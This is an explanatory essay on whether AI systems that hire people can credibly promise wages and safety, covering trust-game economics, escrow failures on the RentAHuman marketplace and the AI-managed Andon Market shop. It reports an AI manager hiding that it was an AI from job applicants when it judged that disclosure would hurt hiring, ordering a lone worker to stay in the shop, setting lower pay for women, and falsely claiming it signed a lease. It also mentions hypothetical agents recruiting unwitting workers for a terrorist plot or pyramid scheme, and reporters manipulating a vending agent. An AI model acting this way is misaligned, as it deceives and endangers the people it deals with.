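# Whether an AI can credibly promise to pay and protect the people it hires

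## Why a hired person must decide whether to believe an AI employer

An AI employer is an AI system that sets a task for a person and promises something in return. Economists call the party that commissions work the principal, so such a system is also called an AI principal, whether it acts for an owner or for itself. This kind of hiring needs little new technology. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that an AI agent with a user's login and credit card can already message workers on labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, fill in the forms and deliver the final payment. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, serves AI agents directly. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) summarises its documentation, which describes how an agent can search for people, post a job, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence and release the money.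 However, the survey found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human work across institutions.

So far the jobs are small and sometimes odd. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes one person who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", and another who earned €9 for walking in circles outside Porto's city hall. The sign was not quite accurate, because a Hungarian artist had offered the money to test the site. The founder says that humans who run or use agents still post most of the listings, but outsiders cannot verify from the public data who is behind any one of them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) likewise concludes that a person who takes a job there cannot tell a human employer from an automated one.

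A worker hired by an AI has to decide whether to rely on a stranger's word. The worker would like a credible commitment, meaning a promise that the recipient has reason to believe because the promiser either cannot break it or would be worse off breaking it than keeping it.

### One errand

Suppose an AI principal asks a worker to cross town, photograph a building and send the pictures, and promises to pay 100 afterwards. The trip costs the worker 40 in fares and time. The pictures are worth 125 to the AI principal, so it gains 25 if it pays as agreed.

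This is a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that reliance. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) sets out the standard version with four letters for the payoffs, and the errand fits it directly. The subscript 1 marks the worker and 2 the AI principal.

| Outcome | Worker | AI principal |
|---|---|---|
| The worker refuses | P1 = 0 | P2 = 0 |
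| The worker does the errand and the AI principal pays | R1 = 60 | R2 = 25 |
| The worker does the errand and the AI principal keeps the money | S1 = −40 | T2 = 125 |

If the worker estimates the chance of payment as p, accepting is worth 100p − 40 on average, so the worker should accept only if p is above 0.4.

A higher offer does not solve the problem, because an employer that doesn't intend to pay can promise any amount. A promise of 400 for the same trip would lower the threshold to 10 percent. But the pictures are worth only 125, so an employer that meant to pay 400 would be planning to lose 275. A very generous offer should therefore lower the worker's estimate of p.

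Once the pictures have arrived, an AI principal that cares only about this errand is better off by 100 if it keeps the money. A worker who expects this turns down the errand. Raub shows that, with rational players, this is the only equilibrium in which neither side could do better by changing its choice at any step. Yet both would have been better off if the errand had been done and paid for, the worker by 60 and the AI principal by 25.

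### Bonds, also called hostages

A promiser can make a promise believable by putting something at risk. Schelling (1980; first published 1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both want the prisoner's promise of silence to be believable, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe it. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to a blackmailable act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, to give himself a reason to keep quiet. Economists call anything that serves this purpose a hostage. A plainer word is bond, meaning something of value that the promiser loses if it breaks the promise.

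Raub gives the condition under which a bond binds. The promiser moves first and decides whether to post it, and forfeits it only if the other side relies on the promise and the promiser then cheats. Write K2 for what the bond is worth to the promiser. The promiser will keep its word if

K2 > T2 − R2,

that is, if losing the bond would hurt more than cheating would gain. In the errand the gain from cheating is 125 − 25 = 100, so the bond must be worth more than 100. That figure assumes that cheating always costs the bond. If the AI principal would forfeit it only half the time, because the evidence is unclear or nobody checks, the expected loss is half of K2 and the bond must be worth more than 200. A bond of 50 proves very little, since a cheat could post it, lose it and still come out 50 ahead of an honest employer.

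K2 should be measured by what the hostage is worth to the promiser, which outsiders misjudge. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives two examples. In the Norse myth, the wolf Fenrir lets the gods bind him only while the god Tyr keeps a hand between his jaws, and the gods decide that binding the wolf is worth the loss of the hand. In twelfth-century England, King Stephen took John Marshal's son as security for the surrender of a castle. Marshal broke the deal and said he had the means to make more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. Both Fenrir and Stephen had overestimated what the hostage meant to the other side. A worker hired by an AI has to make the same kind of guess, but it is harder. If the AI is spending its owner's money, the owner bears the loss from a forfeiture, which restrains the AI only to the extent that its choices take the owner's losses into account.

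Where a forfeited bond goes therefore matters a good deal. A bond that is destroyed can deter cheating but leaves a cheated worker 40 out of pocket, whereas one that passes to the worker also provides compensation. Raub calls the bond's value to the disappointed party K1 and distinguishes it from K2, because the two can differ widely. An employee who buys a house near a new job has posted a bond that is costly to lose but worthless to the employer, whereas a contract to repay training costs gives the employer something back. In the errand, if the worker would collect 20 whenever the AI principal failed to pay, the chance of payment would need to exceed only 25 percent, and with compensation of 40 the worker could not lose money. Compensation protects the worker even if the AI principal is indifferent to losses, so a worker who cannot tell what motivates the AI principal has better reason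 to rely on compensation than on deterrence. It also covers honest failures to pay, such as those caused by a frozen account, and Raub's model requires it when the risk of such mishaps is high. In laboratory experiments that Raub cites, compensation had a strong effect on trust.

A worker who stands to collect a cash bond if the employer cheats has a motive to allege cheating, so somebody has to judge the allegation. Friedman describes a similar problem in a sale of rice for later delivery. A cash deposit discourages the buyer from backing out, but it gives the seller a reason to back out, since the seller can keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. A hostage who is precious to the giver but useless to the holder avoids this problem. Cash does not, because it is useful to everyone.

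Bonds can also be too large if an honest employer can lose its bond by mistake. Suppose the employer hopes to earn 25 from hiring and posts a bond of 150. A one-in-six chance of losing the bond would cancel the whole gain, and with a larger bond or a higher chance of loss, the employer would rather not hire.

Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, treats hostages as one of several safeguards, along with audits, disclosure and private procedures for settling disputes. Parties without better safeguards have even used curses. Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750 BC record treaties in which a ruler cursed himself should he fail to send troops. Williamson's main concern is what happens when no safeguard is available. Some transactions then move inside a single firm, and some never take place. A worker cannot absorb an AI employer into a firm, so the remaining outcome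 is that the worker refuses the job. If the AI would have paid honestly, that refusal is a loss, and it does not appear in any statistics.

### Repeated work, small steps and payment in advance

An employer may also pay so that people will work for it again. Suppose the AI principal expects a series of errands, each worth 25 to it after wages, and that nobody will work for it again once it cheats. Let d be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one, a number between 0 and 1 that combines its patience with the chance that there is a next round. Future errands are then worth 25d/(1 − d) today, and paying is worthwhile only if that is at least the 100 it could keep by cheating, which requires d ≥ 0.8. If the AI discounted future errands only because it might be shut down between jobs, it would gain by cheating whenever that risk exceeded one in five.

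The figure of 0.8 depends on assumptions that favor the employer. If later workers heard about the cheating only half the time, d would have to be about 0.89. If one unusual job paid a wage of 1,000 while the ordinary ones still brought in 25, which Raub calls a golden opportunity, d would have to be almost 0.98. An employer that knows which job is its last has no reason of this kind to pay for it. The whole argument also requires that the record of cheating stay attached to the employer that cheated, and copying or retraining an AI system can prevent that.

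Schelling recommends cutting a large bargain into small ones. If the errand had four legs, each costing the worker 10 and each followed by 25 in wages, the worker would never have more than 10 at stake and could stop at the first missed payment. But many physical tasks can't be divided this way. A worker who travels three quarters of the way to a building can't photograph it, so the AI employer would be paying for legs that are worthless to it unless the worker finishes.

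Payment in full before the work reverses the trust game. The AI principal now risks 100 to get pictures worth 125, so it should pay only if the chance that the worker performs is above 80 percent. The worker already has the 100 and saves 40 by staying at home. A possible compromise is an advance of 40, which ensures that the worker cannot lose by accepting. But after receiving the advance, a purely self-interested worker would make the trip only if the chance of being paid the remaining 60 were more than two-thirds.

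Escrow is meant to protect both sides from this risk. Before the work starts, the employer puts the money out of its own reach with a custodian, which may be a person, a platform or a program. The custodian releases the money when a stated condition is met. The worker then has to trust the custodian and the wording of the condition instead of the employer.

### What an AI principal may have to lose

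Schelling observes that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because nobody lends to or contracts with a party that no court can reach, so the right to be sued is in effect the power to make a promise. Schelling also lists circumstances in which that power fails: the promiser has no assets to pay damages, debtors cannot be imprisoned, or there is no audience before which to stake a reputation.

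A human employer usually avoids at least one of these problems, but an AI employer may face all of them at once. It has no body to arrest, it may own nothing, and it may lack an identity that lasts from one job to the next. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running machine commerce on blockchains, accepts that shame, prison and fines cannot really constrain an AI agent. The proposal relies instead on a cryptographic identity, which proves that a particular agent signed a particular message, and on the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules.

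How much a worker must rely on an AI employer's own promise depends on who runs the system. If a known company runs it, that company is the operator, able to change the system or switch it off, and the worker can seek payment from the company even if the system has no money of its own. The worker needs the company's name, a court that will hear the claim and some confidence that the company is solvent. The company might still argue that its software exceeded its instructions. Krook lists several ways this can happen, including error and malicious text that a third party has inserted into the system's inputs.

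If an AI employer has funds but no visible owner, the worker has nobody to sue. The AI can still set money aside in a bond or an escrow account, which can pay the worker without a defendant. That may be enough for an ordinary wage, but the worker is protected only up to the amount set aside.

An AI principal that seeks power for itself is much harder to believe. It may offer a share of something it does not yet have, and if it succeeded, nobody could hold it to the offer. The economist Roger Myerson has modelled this problem for rulers and the supporters who bring them to power. In Raub's terms, the gain from cheating grows with the prize, while any bond posted beforehand stays the same size. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law humans and AI systems in conflict would each do best by disabling the other, even if this badly harmed both.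 They propose giving AI systems the private-law rights that corporations have to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for injury, which could lead to many small, repeated and mutually useful deals. The proposal would supply two of the things missing from Schelling's list, a party that can contract and assets it can forfeit. It would help a worker less if the AI employer expected soon to be out of any court's reach, because its assets and later deals would then matter little to it compared with the prize.

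### Wages are easier to secure than safety

Everything so far concerns wages, which are about the easiest thing to guarantee. Both sides know the amount beforehand, it is due on a set day, and paying it settles the obligation completely. A promise to protect the worker from injury, arrest or retaliation lacks most of these features.

If an errand carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs the worker 20,000, the risk adds an average of 20 to the cost of the trip. Without protection, the chance of payment must then exceed 60 percent, up from 40, for the job to be worth taking. An honest AI employer can afford to promise to cover accidents, since the average cost of 20 comes out of a gain of 25. But when an accident happens, keeping the promise costs 20,000, and a bond that secures it must be worth more than that, two hundred times the bond that secured the wage. Concern for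 future business gives the employer little reason to pay, because the gains from 800 later errands, at 25 each, would only just equal the bill. An escrow account holding 100 covers the wage but not the injury, so the worker could be paid in full and still be ruined.

Arrest is a different kind of risk, because the employer cannot prevent it. Krook imagines an AI agent that splits a terrorist plot into separate purchases: fertiliser, a backpack, storage space, tickets to a sporting event. Each purchase is legal, and a worker who makes one without knowing its purpose is what English law calls an innocent agent, a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime. A worker who suspects the truth and chooses not to ask may still be guilty. In another case, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme with hired help. The user and the developer intended no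 crime, and the law does not treat the agent as a person, so the workers are the only people a court might convict, depending on what they knew. An AI employer can promise to pay for a lawyer but cannot promise an acquittal. The worker's best protection is to learn what the task is for, which the employer may be hiding.

The worker may face retaliation from people the errand has harmed, or from the AI principal itself if the worker has learned too much or refuses the next job. For protection against the AI principal, the worker needs it to promise not to retaliate. Like the promise Schelling's prisoner wants to give, this is a promise to refrain from doing something, so there is no date by which the AI has fully kept it. A bond could support the promise only if a custodian held the bond for as long as the danger lasted and could establish afterwards who had done the harm.

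## RentAHuman: a marketplace with escrow where workers still went unpaid

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer who had worked on cryptocurrency projects, launched RentAHuman in February 2026. The marketplace holds payments in escrow, so workers should not have to trust whoever posts the job. Yet a researcher who did a job there in its first weeks was not paid, and a journalist who spent two days looking for work earned nothing. The researcher had finished the work before the escrow applied to it, so the payment was unprotected even though the escrow did not malfunction.

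### From listing to payment

An AI agent can connect to RentAHuman through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to use outside software, or through a programming interface (API) that takes instructions from any program with a valid key. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, the agent can then message applicants and fund the escrow by card or in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. People can also post jobs through the website.

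Workers create a profile with their location, skills and hourly rate. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026), they can wait for an agent to contact them or apply for a fixed-price job on a public board. RentAHuman calls these jobs bounties, and each can have one opening or several hundred. Applying doesn't entitle a worker to the money, because the poster still has to choose whom to hire.

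In early December 2026, RentAHuman's front page described a four-step process. The poster sets the task and the kind of proof it wants, picks a worker (or lets an AI agent pick), checks the proof, and then approves the work and releases the money from escrow. Payment depends on the poster's approval. The page did not specify when the poster must put the money in escrow, so a worker reading a listing could not assume the advertised sum was already there.

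RentAHuman's front page shows more than 787,000 profiles but not how many jobs have been completed or paid. Most of the profiles date from the early months. The site reported 539,000 workers within two weeks of its launch and, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), more than 776,000 by July. There are far fewer jobs. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* put the number of job ads at over 11,000, but that figure probably counts the places available for workers rather than the ads. Two researchers who downloaded every public listing on 20 February found only 303, offering 12,049 places in total, and the site's "total bounties" counter also showed 12,049 that day. That is about one place for every 45 of the 539,000 workers.

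Workers had almost nowhere else to find this kind of work. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched two competing sites on 31 May and found one job on one and none on the other. With so many people competing for so few jobs, a worker has some reason to do the task before applying and include the result in the application.

### Completed jobs with nobody hired

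The 303 listings come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, in which independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar examined how people were misusing the site. Each record included the price, the number of places, the job's status and an identifier for the poster. The identifier starts with a prefix that depends on how the poster logged in. RentAHuman's server appears to assign this prefix, so a poster cannot choose it. Going by the prefixes, 204 listings came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 API and MCP listings, about a third of the total, programmatic posts.

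Each record also had a field for the type of poster. It read "human" in 300 of the 303 records, including every programmatic post, so a worker could have learned almost nothing from it. The count may be off by a few, since the paper also describes an account named OmegaAI Bot that posted through the API under the label "other".

The status field was not much more informative. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but the records for 35 of them showed no worker places filled. Evidently a poster could mark a job completed without accepting anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect "engage-then-ghost", their term for a poster collecting finished work from applicants and then disappearing. That would produce such records, but there are innocent explanations too. The poster might have hired someone outside the site, given up on the job or published it only as a test, or the count of filled places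 might have failed to update.

To see the process from the worker's side, one of the two researchers applied for a job to follow a public Instagram page. The researcher followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

### Why the escrow had nothing to release

The Instagram job went wrong in four steps:

1. The poster advertised a payment for following the page. It did not yet owe anybody anything, because it had not chosen a worker.
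2. The researcher applied, followed the page and sent the screenshot, all before hearing back.
3. The poster now had its follower. Accepting the application would have created a duty to pay and brought the poster nothing more.
4. The poster left the application unanswered. Escrow pays for work by an accepted worker, so the researcher had no claim on it.

Unlike the worker in the trust game, the researcher relied only on an advertisement, and the poster had not promised the researcher anything. A larger deposit would have made no difference, because even the full price, placed in escrow on the first day, would have stayed there until the poster accepted someone or withdrew the money.

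An honest employer can cause the same loss. Suppose three people each make the trip across town from the earlier example, at a cost of 40, and send their photographs with their applications. The AI principal picks one and pays that person 100 as promised. Each applicant has a one-in-three chance of being picked, so each earns about 33 on average and loses about 7 after the cost of the trip. The trip would be worth making only if the employer had chosen the worker beforehand.

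Following an Instagram page takes a few seconds, so each unpaid worker loses very little. The poster's savings can add up, since some social-media jobs offered 500 places at $1 each. Few workers would complain over such a small loss, let alone sue. The median listing in the February sample offered $25 per worker, and more than a third offered under $10.

No one knows how often this happens. Mehta and Deshkumar call the practice widespread and systematic, but one test job and an ambiguous status field are not enough evidence for that claim. The site was also about two weeks old and had few completed transactions. Since 57 percent of the listings dated from its launch week, early users may have been experimenting.

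The study also doesn't prove that an AI was behind each programmatic post, since a person can use an API key too. It does have good evidence of automation. One MCP account published 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, and some posters asked for results to be sent to a web address that exists only on the poster's own computer, where a program could collect them. But a person may have written that program and decided what it would offer. Mehta and Deshkumar do not say which channel the Instagram job came through, so the poster who failed to pay may well have been human, though the escrow has the same weakness either way.

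Later data do not show how many workers get paid. In YeckehZaare's sample from 31 May, 531 of 981 listings were already cancelled. YeckehZaare warns against treating these as failed or rejected work, because the public records do not show who did a job or who received money. The study also did not separate the requirements for applying from those for finishing a job, so it cannot show how often people work before they are accepted.

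### What happened to other workers

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, put himself up for hire in February. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, well below the default of $50, and then for $5, but no agent contacted him at either rate. He then turned to the public board, where he applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and never heard back. An AI agent accepted him almost at once for a $110 delivery of flowers to the AI company Anthropic, but he discovered that it was a publicity stunt for a start-up and ignored the agent's next message. By the following day the agent had sent ten messages asking whether he had delivered the flowers, and it later wrote to his work email.

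His last attempt was a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* adds that he took a taxi to collect them and his contact changed the meeting point on the way. When he arrived, he was told that the flyers were not ready and to come back in the afternoon.

Rogers earned nothing in two days. He turned down the flower delivery, and the flyer job collapsed before he could start. Neither account describes an employer that refused to pay for finished work. His clearest loss was the taxi fare, which an escrow account holding the full price of the job would not have refunded. At 50 cents a flyer, a $10 ride would take 20 flyers to recover.

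Some workers do get paid. ITC.ua (2026) reports that on 4 February an X user called Form_young posted screenshots of a job, the finished work and a $100 payment. The job was to spend about an hour in public with a large sign reading "AN AI PAID ME TO HOLD THIS SIGN". ITC.ua presents this as the first documented case of an AI paying a person for a physical task, although the screenshots come from the worker and cannot show whether a person was directing the agent. The case is also weak evidence about ordinary jobs, such as collecting a parcel, because this employer had an unusual incentive to pay. Without the payment the sign would have been false, and a complaint from the worker would have ruined the stunt.

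A job in March ended in a dispute over whether the worker had been paid. The anonymous operators of Lobsty Klawfman, an AI agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, said it had hired a man in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to release a lobster into the sea. According to Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like…*, the operators let the agent choose from about 70 candidates, and it picked Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez. Alvarez rented a dinghy, released the lobster and posted photographs and underwater video. The agent wrote that the $270 payment had left escrow, but Alvarez wrote that he had worked for two days and had not been paid. The operators replied that they had sent the money and that the site might be at fault.

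The agent had chosen Alvarez before he did the work, so his complaint has a different cause from the researcher's. If both sides were telling the truth, the money left escrow but did not reach him. An Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary checked the site's payment page and found that it relied on ordinary cards and bank transfers, which many people in poor or sanctioned countries cannot receive. While registering as a worker, the lawyer had learned that bounties were not available in Iran.

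Lobsty Klawfman relied on its operators to check the proof from the lobster job because it could not view images or video. They watched the footage and told it that the moment of release was missing. The agent then scolded Alvarez in public. A worker who sends photographs to such an employer depends on whoever describes them, and may not know that person exists.

### Would disclosure or a locked escrow help?

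Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that RentAHuman label its posters accurately and show whether each job came through the website, the API or MCP. By the end of May the labels had improved somewhat. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare judged to advertise a real task, 71 on RentAHuman were labeled as posted by an agent or bot. But nobody had verified those labels, and iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reported in October that identification still depended on what each user declared. A poster who expects an AI label to put workers off can claim to be human. RentAHuman could display the channel more reliably, since its server records it, though this would not reveal who gave the agent its instructions.

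Disclosure would not have got the researcher paid for the Instagram job. Its main use is to prompt workers to ask better questions before accepting a job, such as whether the employer can see the photographs it requests and which person or company legally owes the wage.

Their other proposal, which comes closer to the cause, is an escrow lock that would prevent a poster from closing a job after people have applied unless the poster pays or formally rejects them. But a poster could still reject applicants without paying them. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* (2026) mentions a $40 parcel pickup that attracted 30 applicants. An employer with one place to fill would have to reject 29 of them, and it would be unreasonable to make it pay them all. Under this rule, the researcher could have received a rejection instead of silence and still gone unpaid.

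A better rule would lock the money for a particular worker. The poster would have to accept that worker and deposit the full wage before the work began, and could not withdraw it during the work. Ordinary freelance sites already encourage something similar. PeoplePerHour's *How do I know that I will get paid* advises workers who do not know a client to get the money into escrow before they start.

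An early deposit doesn't protect workers who haven't been accepted, as the rules of two smaller marketplaces show. On KlawWorker, an employer deposits the money when it posts a job but gets it back, less any processing fees, if it cancels before accepting anyone. An applicant who had already done the work would go unpaid there too. A marketplace for workers in Russia has stricter rules, according to Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents. The employer must deposit the reward for every place, plus a 20 percent fee, when it creates the task, and it cannot cancel while accepted workers are busy. These rules protect the workers it has accepted, but the employer can still recover the money for places it never filled.

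Although a platform cannot stop applicants from following an Instagram page before they are accepted for the job, it can warn them that they won't be paid for doing so. It can also block applicants from uploading proof of their work, which removes much of the reason to start early.

Once the money is locked, the employer still decides whether to approve the work. Suppose the AI principal in the photography errand has deposited 100. If it can reject good photographs, keep them and recover its deposit, it gains 100 by cheating, just as it would without escrow. Somebody other than the employer therefore has to judge disputed rejections. An employer that never responds is easier to deal with, because a deadline can trigger payment. According to *How escrow works for fixed-rate jobs*, from the design marketplace Cad Crowd, clients have 14 days to accept the work or request changes. If they do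 neither, the site pays the worker automatically. RentAHuman's front page mentions no such deadline.

Even a well-designed escrow would protect only the worker's pay. Of the 779 task listings YeckehZaare studied, 241 required proof of the worker's identity, and 190 required the worker to use or verify an account on another service. A worker who has revealed their identity or posted from a personal account cannot undo that if the payment does not arrive. Some listings seek help with fraud or deception, which can expose the worker to legal trouble.

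Nearly half of the listings (378) involved action in the physical world, where a worker can get hurt. The share was 75 percent among listings labeled agent or bot and 45 percent among those labeled human. However, the agent and bot listings came from only 20 display names, and YeckehZaare considers the difference unconfirmed. RentAHuman's four-step process ends when the poster releases the money, and its front page has nothing about cover for injuries or legal costs.

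## An AI shop manager whose staff are owed wages by a company

The staff of Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, have an AI manager but hold employment contracts with a known company, whereas people who take jobs on RentAHuman often cannot tell who is hiring them. The start-up Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened the shop on 1 April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

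### Who hired the staff and who owes them

Luna recruited the staff itself. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Luna advertised on Indeed and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each over Google Meet, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had never worked in retail.

Some applicants did not know they were talking to an AI. Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarizes Andon Labs' announcement. When one applicant said the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. One of the first two people it hired told reporters that he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams. Moneywise quotes him as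 saying he was "a little jarred" after the interview, so he seems to have known by then that Luna was an AI.

Andon Labs owed the staff their wages regardless of Luna's silence. In its announcement, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company wrote that it formally employs everyone working at the shop, "with guaranteed pay, fair wages, and full legal protections". Fortune (2026) also names Andon Labs, not the AI, as the employer. Luna has only the company's money to pay with, and it told Sherwood News that it receives no salary. Andon Labs would also bear the loss if the shop failed, although Luna wrote in a post on the shop's website, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, that it owned the outcomes and that the failure would be its own.

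A worker has little reason to study the AI's character if the company reliably guarantees the wages. Let a be the chance that Luna arranges a worker's pay correctly, and c the chance that the company pays if Luna doesn't. The worker's overall chance of being paid is a + (1 − a)c. If c is 0.95, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 increases that chance only from 97.5 to 99.5 percent. If c is 0.2, the same improvement increases it from 60 to 92 percent.

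When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Luna's underlying model has also changed at least twice. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended firing an employee, and on Claude Fable 5 in a later incident in July. Andon Labs owed workers for their hours throughout, but a worker who relied on Luna's disposition would have had to judge it again after each change.

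One employee, who had worked there since the opening, told Pirate Wires (2026) that his manager was "a damn near non-entity" and that he had never had an easier job. The shop's losses worried him more than the firing of his colleague. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) reports a balance of $61,186 after five months. The balance had fallen by about $7,760 a month, and at that pace the rest would last about eight months. His concern makes sense even if his pay is guaranteed, because Andon Labs could pay him for every shift he had worked and still close the shop.

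The tradespeople who fitted out the shop depended more on Luna. It found painters on Yelp and gave them instructions by phone. Like the worker in the photography errand, they had to do their part first, and Luna paid them after they had finished. If Luna had not paid them, they would have needed to show that its promise bound a company they might never have spoken to.

### Fair treatment still depends on the manager

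In August, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* that the shop had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, then shorter hours or dismissal if the lateness continued. But it lost track of the handbook and excused each late arrival, including one of 68 minutes on a Sunday when the employee was working alone.

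Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* describes what happened next, based on the shop's logs. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning because no earlier formal step was on file. Andon Labs staff then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place and asked whether the employee was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this, and a person at the company carried it out. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, acknowledged to TIME that the question about fit had been a leading one.

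Most employers would probably have dismissed someone with this record, and Petersson thinks a human manager would have done it much earlier. So the case is poor evidence that AI managers treat people harshly. But it shows that a handbook written by an AI is a weak promise of fair procedure, because the AI forgot the rules and the company could steer it towards the result the company wanted. An employee who had been late three times could not have known whether to expect a warning, even if their wages were paid in full.

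The same applies to how Luna supervises people. It watches them through security cameras, and after seeing someone on a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the rules on phone use, which Petersson called "dystopian". When an employee working alone wrote that they were stepping out, Luna ordered them to stay before it knew why they were leaving, and insisted that no errand could justify leaving the shop unattended. Obeying could have been dangerous in an emergency.

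If an employee gets hurt, the law gives some protection that doesn't depend on Luna. California requires employers to insure their employees against injuries at work, whoever was at fault. The insurance covers medical care and part of the lost wages, so it addresses the 20,000 accident that an escrow of 100 could not cover. It usually doesn't cover independent contractors, such as self-employed painters.

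Employment law can also entitle staff to more than the AI offered. Only SUCCESS reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it had hired, a gap of about $4,160 over a full-time year. If the report is right and the women did substantially similar work, they could claim the difference from Andon Labs unless it had a lawful reason for the gap. The company could not defend itself by saying that software had set the pay.

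### How an automated promise comes to bind a company

Andon Labs' employment contracts settle who owes the basic wage. The law of automated contracting matters for people like the painters and for anything an AI manager offers beyond those contracts, such as a bonus for covering a Sunday shift.

The main rules in the United States come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, such a program and an individual can form a contract. The act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this from their conduct, such as months of Slack messages.

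The drafters treated the program as a tool, despite the word "agent", and wrote in their official comments that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. This helps the worker, because a company can sometimes escape a contract by showing that a human representative had no authority to make it, and that defense is hard to apply to a tool. The drafters also anticipated programs that learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

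The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

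Suppose Luna promises an employee $50 extra for working on Sunday. Andon Labs gave Luna a budget and the job of managing staff, so it could hardly call the offer unforeseeable. If Luna promised $50,000, the employee would know that something had gone wrong and could not hold the company to it. An offer that is too large to believe is therefore a bad sign in law, as it is in the trust game. The provision would also stop people from profiting by tricking an AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an earlier Andon Labs vending machine into giving away all its stock. The reporters could not easily have argued that they thought the company wanted this.

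In an early case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot, a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for what its chatbot told a passenger. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after the death of a grandmother. It answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

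However, the tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing the chatbot's answer as a contract. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. A worker without a contract could use the same reasoning, for instance if they took a taxi because an AI wrongly told them the company refunds fares. The decision does not bind other courts, though, and a worker whose contract plainly contradicted the AI might find it harder to show that they reasonably relied on it.

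Later lawsuits over AI in hiring have targeted the software's supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that rejected job applicants could sue Workday, whose software screens applications, as an agent of the employers that used it. In May 2025 she let an age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. These were preliminary rulings and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. They may let some workers sue the supplier as well as the employer for discrimination, but they would not make Anthropic liable for wages at Andon Market merely because Luna runs on Claude.

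### When a valid claim brings in no money

These rules make the user of the system liable, but a worker still has to find out who that is. The JURIST commentary names three candidates on RentAHuman: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The account's owner is usually the best answer under the American and UNCITRAL rules, because the owner used the agent to hire. But the worker may see only an account name, and getting a court order to make the platform identify the owner could cost far more than the job paid.

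A worker would do better to get the employer's full legal name in writing and look it up in a public register of companies than to rely on asking the AI. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary.

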